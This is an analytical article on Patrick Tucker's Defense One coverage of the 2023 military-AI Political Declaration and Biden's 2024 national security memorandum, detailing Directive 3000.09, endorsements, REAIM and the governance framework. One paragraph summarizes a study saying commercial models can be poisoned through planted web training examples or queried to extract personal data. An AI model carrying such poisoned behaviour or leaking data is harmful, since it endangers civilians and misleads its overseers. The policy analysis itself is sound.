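# Patrick Tucker's reporting on the Biden-era AI national security memorandum and military AI declaration

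## Patrick Tucker and the Pentagon's existing rules on AI

Patrick Tucker is the science and technology editor of Defense One, an American trade publication on defence and national security. In February 2023 he reported the launch of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding set of commitments that the United States invited other countries to join. In October 2024 he reported President Biden's national security memorandum on AI. In both short articles, he took for granted the rules the Pentagon already had for military AI, chiefly five ethics principles from 2020 and a directive on autonomous weapons that dates from 2012.

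Tucker was deputy editor of the magazine *The Futurist* for nine years and published a book, *The Naked Future: What Happens in a World That Anticipates Your Every Move?*, in 2014. His author page, Defense One's *Patrick Tucker*, lists his story on Biden's memorandum among others from late 2024. Their subjects include AI-powered strike drones, a naval drone experiment, quantum sensing, a plan to counter GPS jammers in Ukraine with mobile phones, the Army's wish for robot forklifts, and a study of immigrants' willingness to enlist. In October 2023 his employer put him in charge of a quarterly series on AI in military operations, according to GovExec's *Defense One Announces Promotions Across Editorial Team* (2023). He still publishes at Defense One, and his *Defense One Futures (2min Trailer)* (2026) introduced a series on American and NATO robots in front-line combat.

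Defense One launched in 2013 and is owned by the media company GovExec. Its readers are largely the people it writes about, with 77% of its audience in the executive branch, Congress and the military, according to GovExec's *Award-Winning Journalists Tara Copp, Jacqueline Feldscher, Jen Hlad, and Caitlin Kenney Join* (2021).

### Reporting from briefings

Governments often have unnamed officials brief reporters on a policy, and hand out a fact sheet, before releasing the full text. Two Defense One stories rely on this kind of early material. For *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023), Tucker drew on a briefing that unnamed State Department and Pentagon officials gave the day before the declaration's launch, and on an emailed statement from Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state who was about to announce it. *White House issues AI guidelines for national-security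 agencies* (2024) reports in its opening sentence that Biden was about to issue the memorandum "today", and relies on one unnamed White House official and a fact sheet. Klepper's *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech's promise* (2024), an Associated Press story timed at 10:28 that morning, also described the rules as forthcoming.

News stories like Tucker's are good evidence of what officials said, when they said it, and how they wanted the policy to look. In 2023 they wanted a contrast with Russia and China, and in 2024 they warned of "strategic surprise" by rivals. Such stories are poor evidence of what a policy requires, because the definitions, exceptions and deadlines are in the policy's text. Tucker could quote the fact sheet's line that agencies must "monitor, assess, and mitigate AI risks", but that line doesn't specify which uses count or who may grant an exception.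 Also, no one can later hold an unnamed official to a statement.

Neither story quotes an outside critic, but Tucker expressed some scepticism himself. He wrote that the declaration would commit its backers "verbally (but not legally)", that language models hallucinate, and that Donald Trump had vowed to repeal Biden's earlier order on AI.

### The five AI ethics principles

Tucker wrote in 2023 that the declaration built on the Pentagon's "lengthy ethical guidelines". The core of those guidelines is in fact short. The secretary of defense adopted five principles on 21 February 2020, and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) reprints them, at a sentence each:

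- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, how developers made it and how it operates, with methods, data sources and documentation that an auditor can inspect.
- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
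- Governable: engineers design AI to do its intended job and to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department keeps the ability to disengage or switch off a deployed system that misbehaves.

Words like "appropriate" and "deliberate" are open to interpretation. Engineers can't test a drone for traceability until someone turns the word into a specific requirement. The Pentagon gave that job to its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and the under secretary for research and engineering. The department calls the whole effort responsible AI and published a strategy for it in June 2022.

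### Directive 3000.09

The more detailed rules concern weapons. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a revised version on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the declaration's launch. The department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that this requirement had prompted the 2023 release. A 2026 order has since started another revision.

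Much of the directive depends on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it; the Pentagon calls that variety "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, although it may track them, time the shot and home in by itself. The 2023 revision specified that a particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. A missile sent to attack a particular formation is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to find any tank of a given model is autonomous. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 version, considers this the most significant clarification in the document in his line-by-line commentary,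 *NOTEWORTHY*. However, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapon" means.

The directive requires every weapon it covers, autonomous or semi-autonomous, to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each strike, though senior officers sometimes talk as if it does. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) explains that his office deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop". He reads the standard as requiring an informed human decision before the military uses force, and that decision can come well before the shot.

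One of his examples is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. When more missiles come in than a sailor can track, the sailor switches it to automatic and it picks its own targets. The commander exercises judgment in authorising its use, and the sailor in switching it to automatic. A harder example is a future air-to-air missile that a pilot fires where communications are down. It turns on its seeker, finds an aircraft by computer vision and destroys it, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz considers the decisions to authorise and launch it sufficient human judgment, as they are for today's radar-guided missiles. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, for which a separate 2022 policy does include a commitment to keep a human in the loop.

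An autonomous weapon needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless its intended use is exempt. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend staffed bases or crewed ships and vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks and target only equipment ("materiel"). The 2023 revision added an exemption for operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, also only by targeting equipment. The remaining exemption covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

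The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is broader than it appears. Scharre points out that it lacks the condition about fast or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". A robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval, and it could fight enemy tanks it wandered near so long as it did not target humans, even though tanks usually have people inside.

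### One weapon through the review

In a hypothetical case, the Army launches a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead, over a battlefield. The drone circles for half an hour and dives on any vehicle that its software recognises as a certain type of enemy rocket launcher, without anyone confirming the target.

The senior review does not apply while engineers build and fly prototypes. It applies once the Army wants to start formal development, which for a smaller programme means after the preliminary design review. First the Army has to classify the weapon. The munition is autonomous because "rocket launchers of this type" is a class of target, not a specific group. It would still be autonomous if it had a second mode in which an operator picks each target. None of the exemptions fits, since the drone goes out to attack and its warhead is lethal. If the Army had doubts, for example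 because it wanted to describe the munition as protection for a convoy of uncrewed trucks, it could ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, an advisory body that the 2023 revision created.

The Army then sends its request to the under secretary for policy, who decides together with the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check seven things:

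1. The design allows appropriate human judgment in the way the Army plans to use the weapon.
2. The munition keeps to the time and area the commander intends. If it cannot, it breaks off or asks the operator, and under heavy jamming only breaking off may be possible.
3. Its targeting logic and planned use account for risks to everything that is not a target, such as a civilian lorry with a similar outline.
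4. The design minimises failures and their consequences, including through protection against tampering and hacking.
5. The Army has a plan for realistic tests, with an enemy who fights back.
6. It has a plan for meeting the AI ethics principles.
7. Lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The Army may not field the munition until officials approve it in a second review, in which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research. The Army now needs results showing that trained crews can use the munition with appropriate judgment and understand its limits, that it performs under realistic conditions, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour. It also needs a completed legal review and a system for monitoring changes in the battlefield or the data that could cause failures.

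If the officials approve the munition, a commander can send it over a given area for a given time, and most of the human judgment goes into that order. The Army might later want to add radar vehicles to the target list, or to use the munition in cities after testing it for open desert. If the change takes the munition substantially outside what the officials approved, the munition has to go through both reviews again.

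The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". In the list of officials who can request a waiver, the 2023 text replaced the 2012 text's "and" with "or", which Scharre takes to mean that any one of them can now ask alone. The waiver does not cover the testing rules or the services' duty to conduct legal reviews, which are in other parts of the directive.

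It is hard to know how the review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to undergo it. At a briefing for civil society groups in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual systems.

### Regulation or restriction

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called the revised directive an inadequate response. Their main objection is that it regulates autonomous weapons instead of restricting them. They want a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and rules for the rest. The directive contains no bans and permits autonomous weapons that target people if senior officials approve them, a requirement the deputy secretary can waive. They also object that nobody has said what an appropriate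 level of judgment is or who decides, and that the revision deleted several references to "control". Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint."

Human Rights Watch is right that "sufficient confidence" is weaker than "ensure", the word it replaced, and Scharre reads the change the same way. The group also worries that a new definition of "unintended engagement" covers only strikes on the wrong target and leaves out other civilian harm. That worry seems overstated, because the definition still includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

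The Pentagon did not dispute the central charge. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Explaining the missing word, an unnamed official told civil society groups that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from judgment, and that the directive still required human judgment. In a fuller defence written after he left the Pentagon, Horowitz argues that every weapon must already comply with the law of war, so an autonomous weapon that could not comply would fail its legal review without any special ban. In his view, "meaningful human control" implies a degree of supervision that many ordinary precision-guided weapons do not meet. He also worries that officers who wrongly believe in a ban will hold back weapons the military needs.

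The two sides agree on what the directive does but disagree on whether case-by-case review can be as effective as a ban. Horowitz reasonably argues that a weapon trained to attack individual people would struggle to pass review. But his argument depends on officials applying the checklist strictly, which outsiders cannot verify while the Pentagon refuses to discuss individual systems.

Human Rights Watch also complained that the directive binds only the Department of Defense and leaves out the CIA, which has used armed drones. Biden addressed AI across the whole government on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of the technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023), section 4.8 of the order required White House officials to oversee the drafting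 of a memorandum on AI for the Pentagon, the State Department and the intelligence agencies. This became the memorandum Tucker reported on a year later.

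## The international declaration on military AI

Eight months before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his administration began asking other governments to adopt rules for military AI much like the Pentagon's own. Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins launched the Political Declaration in The Hague on 16 February 2023. It covers all military uses of AI, from weapons to payroll software. A revised text followed in November 2023, along with the first endorsements from other countries.

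### What Tucker reported

According to Tucker's Defense One article, officials hoped to draw a contrast with what a senior defence official called "the more opaque policies of countries like Russia and China". The official complained that neither country had said publicly what procedures it used to make sure its military AI worked safely and as intended. Jenkins's emailed statement, as Tucker quoted it, did not name either country. She wrote that the declaration aimed to promote responsible behaviour, build an international consensus, and increase transparency and communication, which would reduce the risk of "inadvertent conflict and escalation".

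A State Department official told reporters that U.S. officials wanted "not just a NATO buy-in" but support from Asia and Latin America, and worried that many governments would see the subject as "just a great power competition issue". The worry was reasonable, because officials were also promoting the declaration as a contrast with China and Russia. Tucker reported both messages without remarking on the tension between them.

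Tucker explained why Washington wanted a declaration separate from the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which were already under way. Those talks cover a small part of what militaries do with AI. The declaration would also apply to data collection, development, testing and monitoring.

Tucker singled out the commitment on nuclear weapons. According to the State Department official, any state that signed would agree to involve humans in any potential use of them. Tucker described the other commitments in general terms, as norms for building, testing and running AI so that it works as intended and humans can control it. He was right that the pledge was verbal and not legal. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) confirms that the declaration neither changes states' existing legal obligations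 nor adds new ones. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the declaration.

Tucker appears to have written only one article about the declaration, and it describes a text that lasted less than nine months.

### From 12 practices to 10 measures

The February text lists 12 practices (reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*), and the November text lists 10 measures (reproduced in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, 2023). Negotiators deleted the nuclear provision and moved a promise of continued talks into a separate list of commitments.

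The remaining ten are broad. Militaries should adopt the declaration's principles and take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of AI lawful. Senior officials should oversee high-consequence applications, and personnel should exercise "appropriate care". Developers should minimise unintended bias and document their work so that others can audit it. They should also give each system explicit, well-defined uses, test it throughout its life, and build in safeguards against failure. Users and the officers who approve a system's use should have enough training to understand its limits.

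Steene and Jenks cite the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 as an example of senior oversight. They explain that the bias measure covers only "unintended" bias because a military might deliberately design promotion-screening software to favour certain candidates, such as air defence specialists. An example of a safeguard is the automatic self-destruct system on a space rocket, which reacts much faster than a person could.

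Several changes of wording affect what endorsing states take on:

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | No provision |
| Principles for military AI | Adopt, publish and implement them | Adopt and implement them |
| Conduct of personnel | Appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care |
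| Auditing | Auditable methods, data and documentation | Methods, data and documentation that a state's own defence personnel can see into and audit |
| Training | Understand the system's capabilities and limits | The same, and reduce the risk of automation bias |
| Shutting systems down | Design systems so that they can be disengaged or deactivated | Appropriate safeguards, with deactivation as an example |
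| Protecting civilians | Legal compliance only | Also consider how AI could improve protection |
| Exports | Discuss how to apply the practices to exports of military AI | No provision |

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much and approve its recommendations without thinking. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, welcomes its inclusion. He considers all the changes improvements or very minor, except for the loss of the nuclear provision.

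That seems too generous. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is the central standard of Directive 3000.09, and the revision removed it from the declaration, although the training measure still refers to "context-informed judgments". The revision also removed the word "publish", after officials had criticised China and Russia for not publishing their procedures. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about how they implement the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate. Depp reads the new auditing language as a stronger commitment to accountability. It is stronger inside a defence ministry, but Steene and Jenks say it does not require that outsiders be able to audit anything.

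### The nuclear provision

The revision removed the commitment that Tucker singled out. Depp attributes this to many signatories being reluctant to agree to constraints on nuclear weapons because they thought doing so would legitimise the weapons. The provision was unusual from the start. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* pointed out in February 2023 that Directive 3000.09 did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. Lauren Kahn, then a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, had praised the declaration for promoting human control over them.

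The deletion probably changed little for the states that endorsed the declaration. Of the nine countries known or presumed to have nuclear weapons, only the United States, Britain and France had endorsed it by March 2024. Those three had already promised in a joint statement to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use. An American official, Paul Dean, later invited China and Russia to make a similar statement, according to Fox News. Depp argued that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council were the right group to take up the issue. The declaration was a poor place for it in any case, since most of the dozens of states it was aimed at had no nuclear decisions to make.

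### Who endorsed it

*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, noted at the end of October that officials had not announced any endorsing states, months after the declaration's release.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of endorsing states in London on 1 November 2023. Steene and Jenks count 32 states in that group, and Depp counts 31. Later that month, Vergun's Pentagon news story *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023) gave the total as 47. The U.S. State Department announcement on which that story was based, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), lists 45 countries besides the United States, for a total of 46. Some other differences between published counts depend on whether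 the writer counted the United States.

Horowitz, then still at the Pentagon, said in January 2024 that 51 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the declaration, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* (2024). The total reached 54 in March, when one more country joined during the endorsing countries' first meeting. In late October, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks put the total at close to 60, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024).

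Officials only partly got the wide support they had described to Tucker. More than half the endorsers were European. Japan, South Korea and Singapore joined, as did Bahrain, Morocco, Liberia, Libya and Malawi. But the State Department's November list includes no Latin American countries, and the only one Depp names the following March is the Dominican Republic.

China, Russia, Iran and North Korea stayed out of the declaration. So did India and most Arab and Muslim-majority countries, according to Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’* (2024). Israel, Pakistan, Brazil and Saudi Arabia were also missing in March 2024. Depp was more concerned about two American partners, Norway and the Philippines. He warned that allies that had not agreed on how to use military AI might later object to working alongside American autonomous systems or hosting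 them.

### The March 2024 meeting

The endorsing states first met on 19 and 20 March 2024, behind closed doors at the University of Maryland, which co-hosted the meeting. The university's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024) reports that 161 representatives from 60 countries took part, some of them online. Fourteen of those countries were observers that had not endorsed the declaration.

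Governments including South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were putting the principles into practice, and Pentagon staff demonstrated their responsible AI toolkit. Delegates repeatedly raised the problem of bias in data, which in a military system can lead to discrimination by race or sex or cause software to mistake a civilian for a combatant.

The countries set up three working groups for the following year, as Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reported:

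- Assurance, under the United States and Bahrain, took the most technical measures: well-defined uses, rigorous testing, and safeguards such as an off switch.
- Accountability, under Canada and Portugal, took training, auditable documentation and appropriate care by personnel.
- Oversight, under Austria alone, took legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias.

Together, the groups covered every measure except the general one about adopting the principles. American officials wanted a full meeting every year, hosted by a different country each time, with smaller workshops and wargames in between. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state who opened the conference, said that even defining a system's purpose is harder than it sounds. She gave the example of lawyers fined for using ChatGPT to write briefs that cited invented cases.

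### Objections and replies

Critics objected on the day of the launch that nobody could enforce the declaration. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a non-governmental group in Washington, said in *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) that any state could endorse the principles and then "violate them with impunity". Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, answered a year later that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper" and that its value lay in what states did and in helping them meet the standards. Her answer fairly describes the Maryland meeting but does not address Klare's objection. No one inspects states' compliance, and a government that breaks its promises faces at most some embarrassment. The value Mortelmans described also depends on the meetings continuing.

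The declaration also drew criticism for the countries that had not endorsed it. A critic quoted by TheBlaze in March 2024 called the endorsers a "hodgepodge of nations" and said that the countries whose military AI was most worrying were absent. A State Department official told Breaking Defense that the list was not the "usual suspects", which was true but didn't address the complaint about China and Russia. Jenkins had said at the launch that the United States would engage with any country interested in joining. Horowitz pointed to separate talks on AI safety that Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold. Depp supported the declaration but said that an agreement among countries that already agree mostly writes down an existing norm. He argued that to change anyone's behaviour, the United States had to win over undecided governments in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia.

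Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons were angrier. An official of Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine a new treaty. Human Rights Watch told the United States not to "tinker with political declarations" and to start negotiating binding law, according to iTnews Asia's *Nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*. The UN talks in Geneva work by consensus, so a few governments can block a treaty that a clear majority wants, and the United States was among those opposed. Shannon Bugos of the Arms Control Association thought pressure for a ban in those talks prompted the American proposal.

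The State Department answered that the declaration was not meant to bypass or undermine the UN. An official told Breaking Defense that governments would keep disagreeing there about autonomous weapons, but that this should not stop them from making progress on other uses of AI. The November text also says the declaration is "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere. The deadlock in Geneva is years older than the declaration, so the declaration can't have caused it. But the critics were right that Washington preferred voluntary rules to a treaty, and American policy has since moved further from what they wanted. In September 2026, American and Russian negotiators removed provisions on ethics and oversight from a draft UN agreement on AI weapons, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

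### The declaration and REAIM since 2025

It is unclear whether the United States still supports the declaration. The Trump administration does not appear to have publicly reaffirmed it or withdrawn from it since January 2025, and there is no public sign that the working groups still meet. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from Horowitz and Kahn in February 2026. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* refers to the training and support "previously done" under the declaration and suggests that another forum take over that work. The past tense carries some weight because Horowitz had helped run the effort from the Pentagon, but he was writing as an outsider, not announcing a decision.

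The forum they had in mind was REAIM, the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain that the Netherlands and South Korea started. People often confuse it with the declaration because Jenkins launched the declaration at the first REAIM summit. REAIM also includes companies, academics and campaigners, while the declaration's meetings are for governments. Each summit has produced its own non-binding document, and a country can endorse one without endorsing the declaration. China did so in 2023, when it joined the United States and more than 50 other countries in backing the "Call to Action" from The Hague.

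About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, backed the next document, the "Blueprint for Action" from Seoul in September 2024. It included a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). REAIM thus adopted a version of the commitment that was dropped from the declaration.

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Waldersee (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, that only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its outcome, and that the United States and China did not. Delegates told her that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible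 limits but fear restricting themselves while rivals do not. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

The document, REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), is more specific than the declaration in places. It recommends audit trails, a way of reporting incidents, a designated official for responsible AI in each country, and crisis communication between governments to prevent escalation. It also states that AI systems that help commanders decide should support human judgment, not replace it. Like the declaration, it omits nuclear weapons. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, finds this unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. Depp had blamed the opposite camp for the declaration's omission, which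 suggests that it is hard to find a forum where everyone would accept a promise about nuclear weapons.

More countries signed later. RSIS counted 40 by the end of February, and an undated list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45, including Norway, Pakistan and the Philippines. The summit ended with no indication of whether there would be a fourth.

In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained how that will work.

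## The national security memorandum of October 2024

White House staff spent about a year drafting the memorandum that Executive Order 14110 had called for. Biden issued it on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election. It directed the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments to adopt advanced AI faster. A companion framework listed what they could not do with AI and the safeguards they had to apply to riskier uses.

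### Tucker's two articles

Tucker's Defense One article on the memorandum opened with the officials' argument for adopting AI quickly. They said that private companies were driving progress in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and that China might surprise American agencies if they were slow to adopt it. Agencies would also have to monitor, assess and mitigate risks to privacy, fairness, safety and human rights.

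He then cautioned that models like the one behind ChatGPT hallucinate, producing false statements that sound true. They also return false positives, which in security work can mean flagging an innocent person. The public data they learn from can include personal information about Americans.

Tucker had put these concerns to officials the evening before. According to the White House transcript, *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), he cited a new study of commercial AI in defence and asked what the memorandum would do about the problems the study described. An official answered that every national security system must go through accreditation, a check that it suits its mission. The official added that agencies were still running pilots and experiments and that the White House would keep updating the framework. Tucker reported all of this. The official described a procedure but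 gave no standard for passing it, such as a tolerable rate of false positives.

The official talked about brokers selling Americans' personal information to foreign adversaries, a practice Biden had tried to restrict by executive order in February 2024, but did not address what American agencies might do with the same data. The memorandum does order the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to review their policies on models trained on information traceable to specific Americans, including data that anyone can buy.

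The transcript also shows that Tucker handled his quotes loosely, though not in ways that change the substance. He attributed two officials' words to one, and wrote "well aware" where the transcript has "acutely aware". In another quote, he described AI itself as "rooted in the premise" that frontier models will shape military competition, when the official was describing the administration's approach to AI.

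The study was two days old, and Tucker had covered it on 22 October in Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wrote it with Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that policymakers worry too much about AI helping someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, and that the more pressing danger is AI that militaries use for surveillance and for finding targets.

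Their argument about civilians starts from training data. Commercial models learn correlations from huge collections of web data that include personal information. A false match does little harm when a company is choosing whom to send an advertisement, but in targeting it can lead to an innocent person's death. Khlaaf told Tucker that belonging to the same WhatsApp group as a Hamas member should not be a death sentence.

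The study argues that adversaries can easily tamper with commercial models. An attacker can plant malicious examples in web pages that developers later use for training, or extract personal data from a finished model by querying it. Nobody can fully trace where the training data came from or who labelled it. The study concludes that militaries may need to keep their AI entirely separate from commercial models.

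Khlaaf and colleagues ran no experiments. On manipulation, they rely on published security research in which people carried out such attacks, and this is the stronger half of their case. On civilian deaths, their main evidence is journalism about Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that Israel used in Gaza. Tucker added a report by the Israeli publication +972 that Lavender was wrong nearly 10% of the time. He also described Lavender and Where's Daddy as foundation models, the broad class that includes ChatGPT, but the study states that they are not and treats them as a precedent. Its evidence on foundation models themselves is mostly proposals and sales pitches, such as Microsoft's suggestion that the image generator DALL-E could help the Pentagon train systems to see a battlefield.

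The mistake matters for Tucker's caution about the memorandum because it made the danger from ChatGPT-like tools look better documented than it was. His concern was still reasonable, since a language model that reads personal data to find suspects could make the same kind of error as Lavender, and the memorandum directed agencies to start using such models quickly.

### What the memorandum ordered

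The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has three aims. The first is for the United States to lead the world in developing safe AI, through measures such as faster visas for skilled foreigners, quicker permits for data centres and power plants, and better protection of AI companies from foreign spies. The second is to use powerful AI in national security, with safeguards, mainly by changing how agencies hire people and buy software. The third is to build international rules for AI with allies, including by promoting the Political Declaration.

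The orders come with deadlines, counted in days from 24 October. As calendar dates, the main ones in the memorandum and the framework were:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 November 2024 | The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence's office form a working group on buying AI |
| 8 December 2024 | Chief AI officers from the main agencies form a coordination group |
| 23 December 2024 | Every agency covered has a chief AI officer and an AI governance board |
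| 21 February 2025 | The National Security Agency can run classified tests of models' hacking abilities |
| 22 April 2025 | The AI Safety Institute seeks to test at least two frontier models and issues guidance on testing; departments issue their own rules; agencies start applying the minimum safeguards |
| 22 May 2025 | The working group recommends changes to procurement rules |
| 21 July 2025 | Departments report to the president on their progress |

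The AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, became the government's main point of contact with AI developers. It was to test new models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. The Energy Department was responsible for nuclear risks. Testing was voluntary for companies, and the April deadline was "subject to private sector cooperation". In its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called the memorandum progress but wanted compulsory requirements.

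Tucker's article presented the institute as one of the steps the White House had taken to reduce AI risks, "particularly in government use". But the institute's responsibilities under the memorandum explicitly exclude evaluating AI that the government might use for national security. The agency that wants to use such a system must evaluate it under the rules in the framework.

### What the framework prohibited and required

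The memorandum is mostly about frontier models. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) covers any AI that forms part of a national security system, broadly the computer systems that agencies use for intelligence, military command and weapons. Agencies may not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

- profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of legal rights such as free speech;
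- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex or religion;
- infer a person's emotions, except for a lawful and justified reason;
- infer traits such as religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
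- make the final decision on someone's immigration status;
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader;
- remove the human from critical steps in a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Several of these restrict less than they seem to. The item on unlawful discrimination covers conduct that was already illegal, and the items on casualty estimates and intelligence reports only set conditions. The immigration and nuclear items come closest to outright bans.

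High-impact uses are legal but need safeguards. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to safety, privacy or civil rights, among other things. The framework lists activities that are presumed to be high-impact, including tracking people in real time by biometrics alone, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and running malicious software that rewrites itself without human oversight. Hiring, promotion and medical decisions about government staff form a separate category with extra protections.

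Before using high-impact AI, an agency has to assess its benefits and risks, check the quality of the data, test the system in realistic conditions and look for bias. It also has to train the operators, make someone accountable for decisions, and monitor the system once it is in use. The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these safeguards for up to a year at a time, and can renew the waiver.

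### A surveillance model under the framework

Suppose an intelligence agency licenses a commercial language model to help choose whom to watch. The model reads intercepted messages, travel records and purchased location data, ranks people by their resemblance to past terrorism suspects, and writes a paragraph about each. An analyst reads the paragraphs and nominates some of the people for surveillance.

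The agency would first check the prohibited uses, which would bar it from having the model pick out people solely for attending a protest. It could still have the model pick out protesters who had also travelled to a certain country, because the protest would then not be the sole reason.

Next the agency would decide whether the use is high-impact. It very likely is, since the model significantly influences whether the agency classifies someone as a threat, and surveillance can affect constitutional rights. The agency might argue otherwise if every target were a foreigner abroad. But the data would still contain Americans' messages, because foreign intelligence programmes collect large volumes of them without a warrant, according to an article on the law and policy site Just Security.

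The agency would then have to show that the model does the job better than the alternatives, such as an ordinary database search. If the vendor refused to reveal its training data, the agency could rely on a description of where the data came from, which is much weaker than the traceability that Khlaaf and colleagues want. Where practicable, a reviewer who had not helped develop the system would evaluate it, but that reviewer could be the agency's own chief AI officer.

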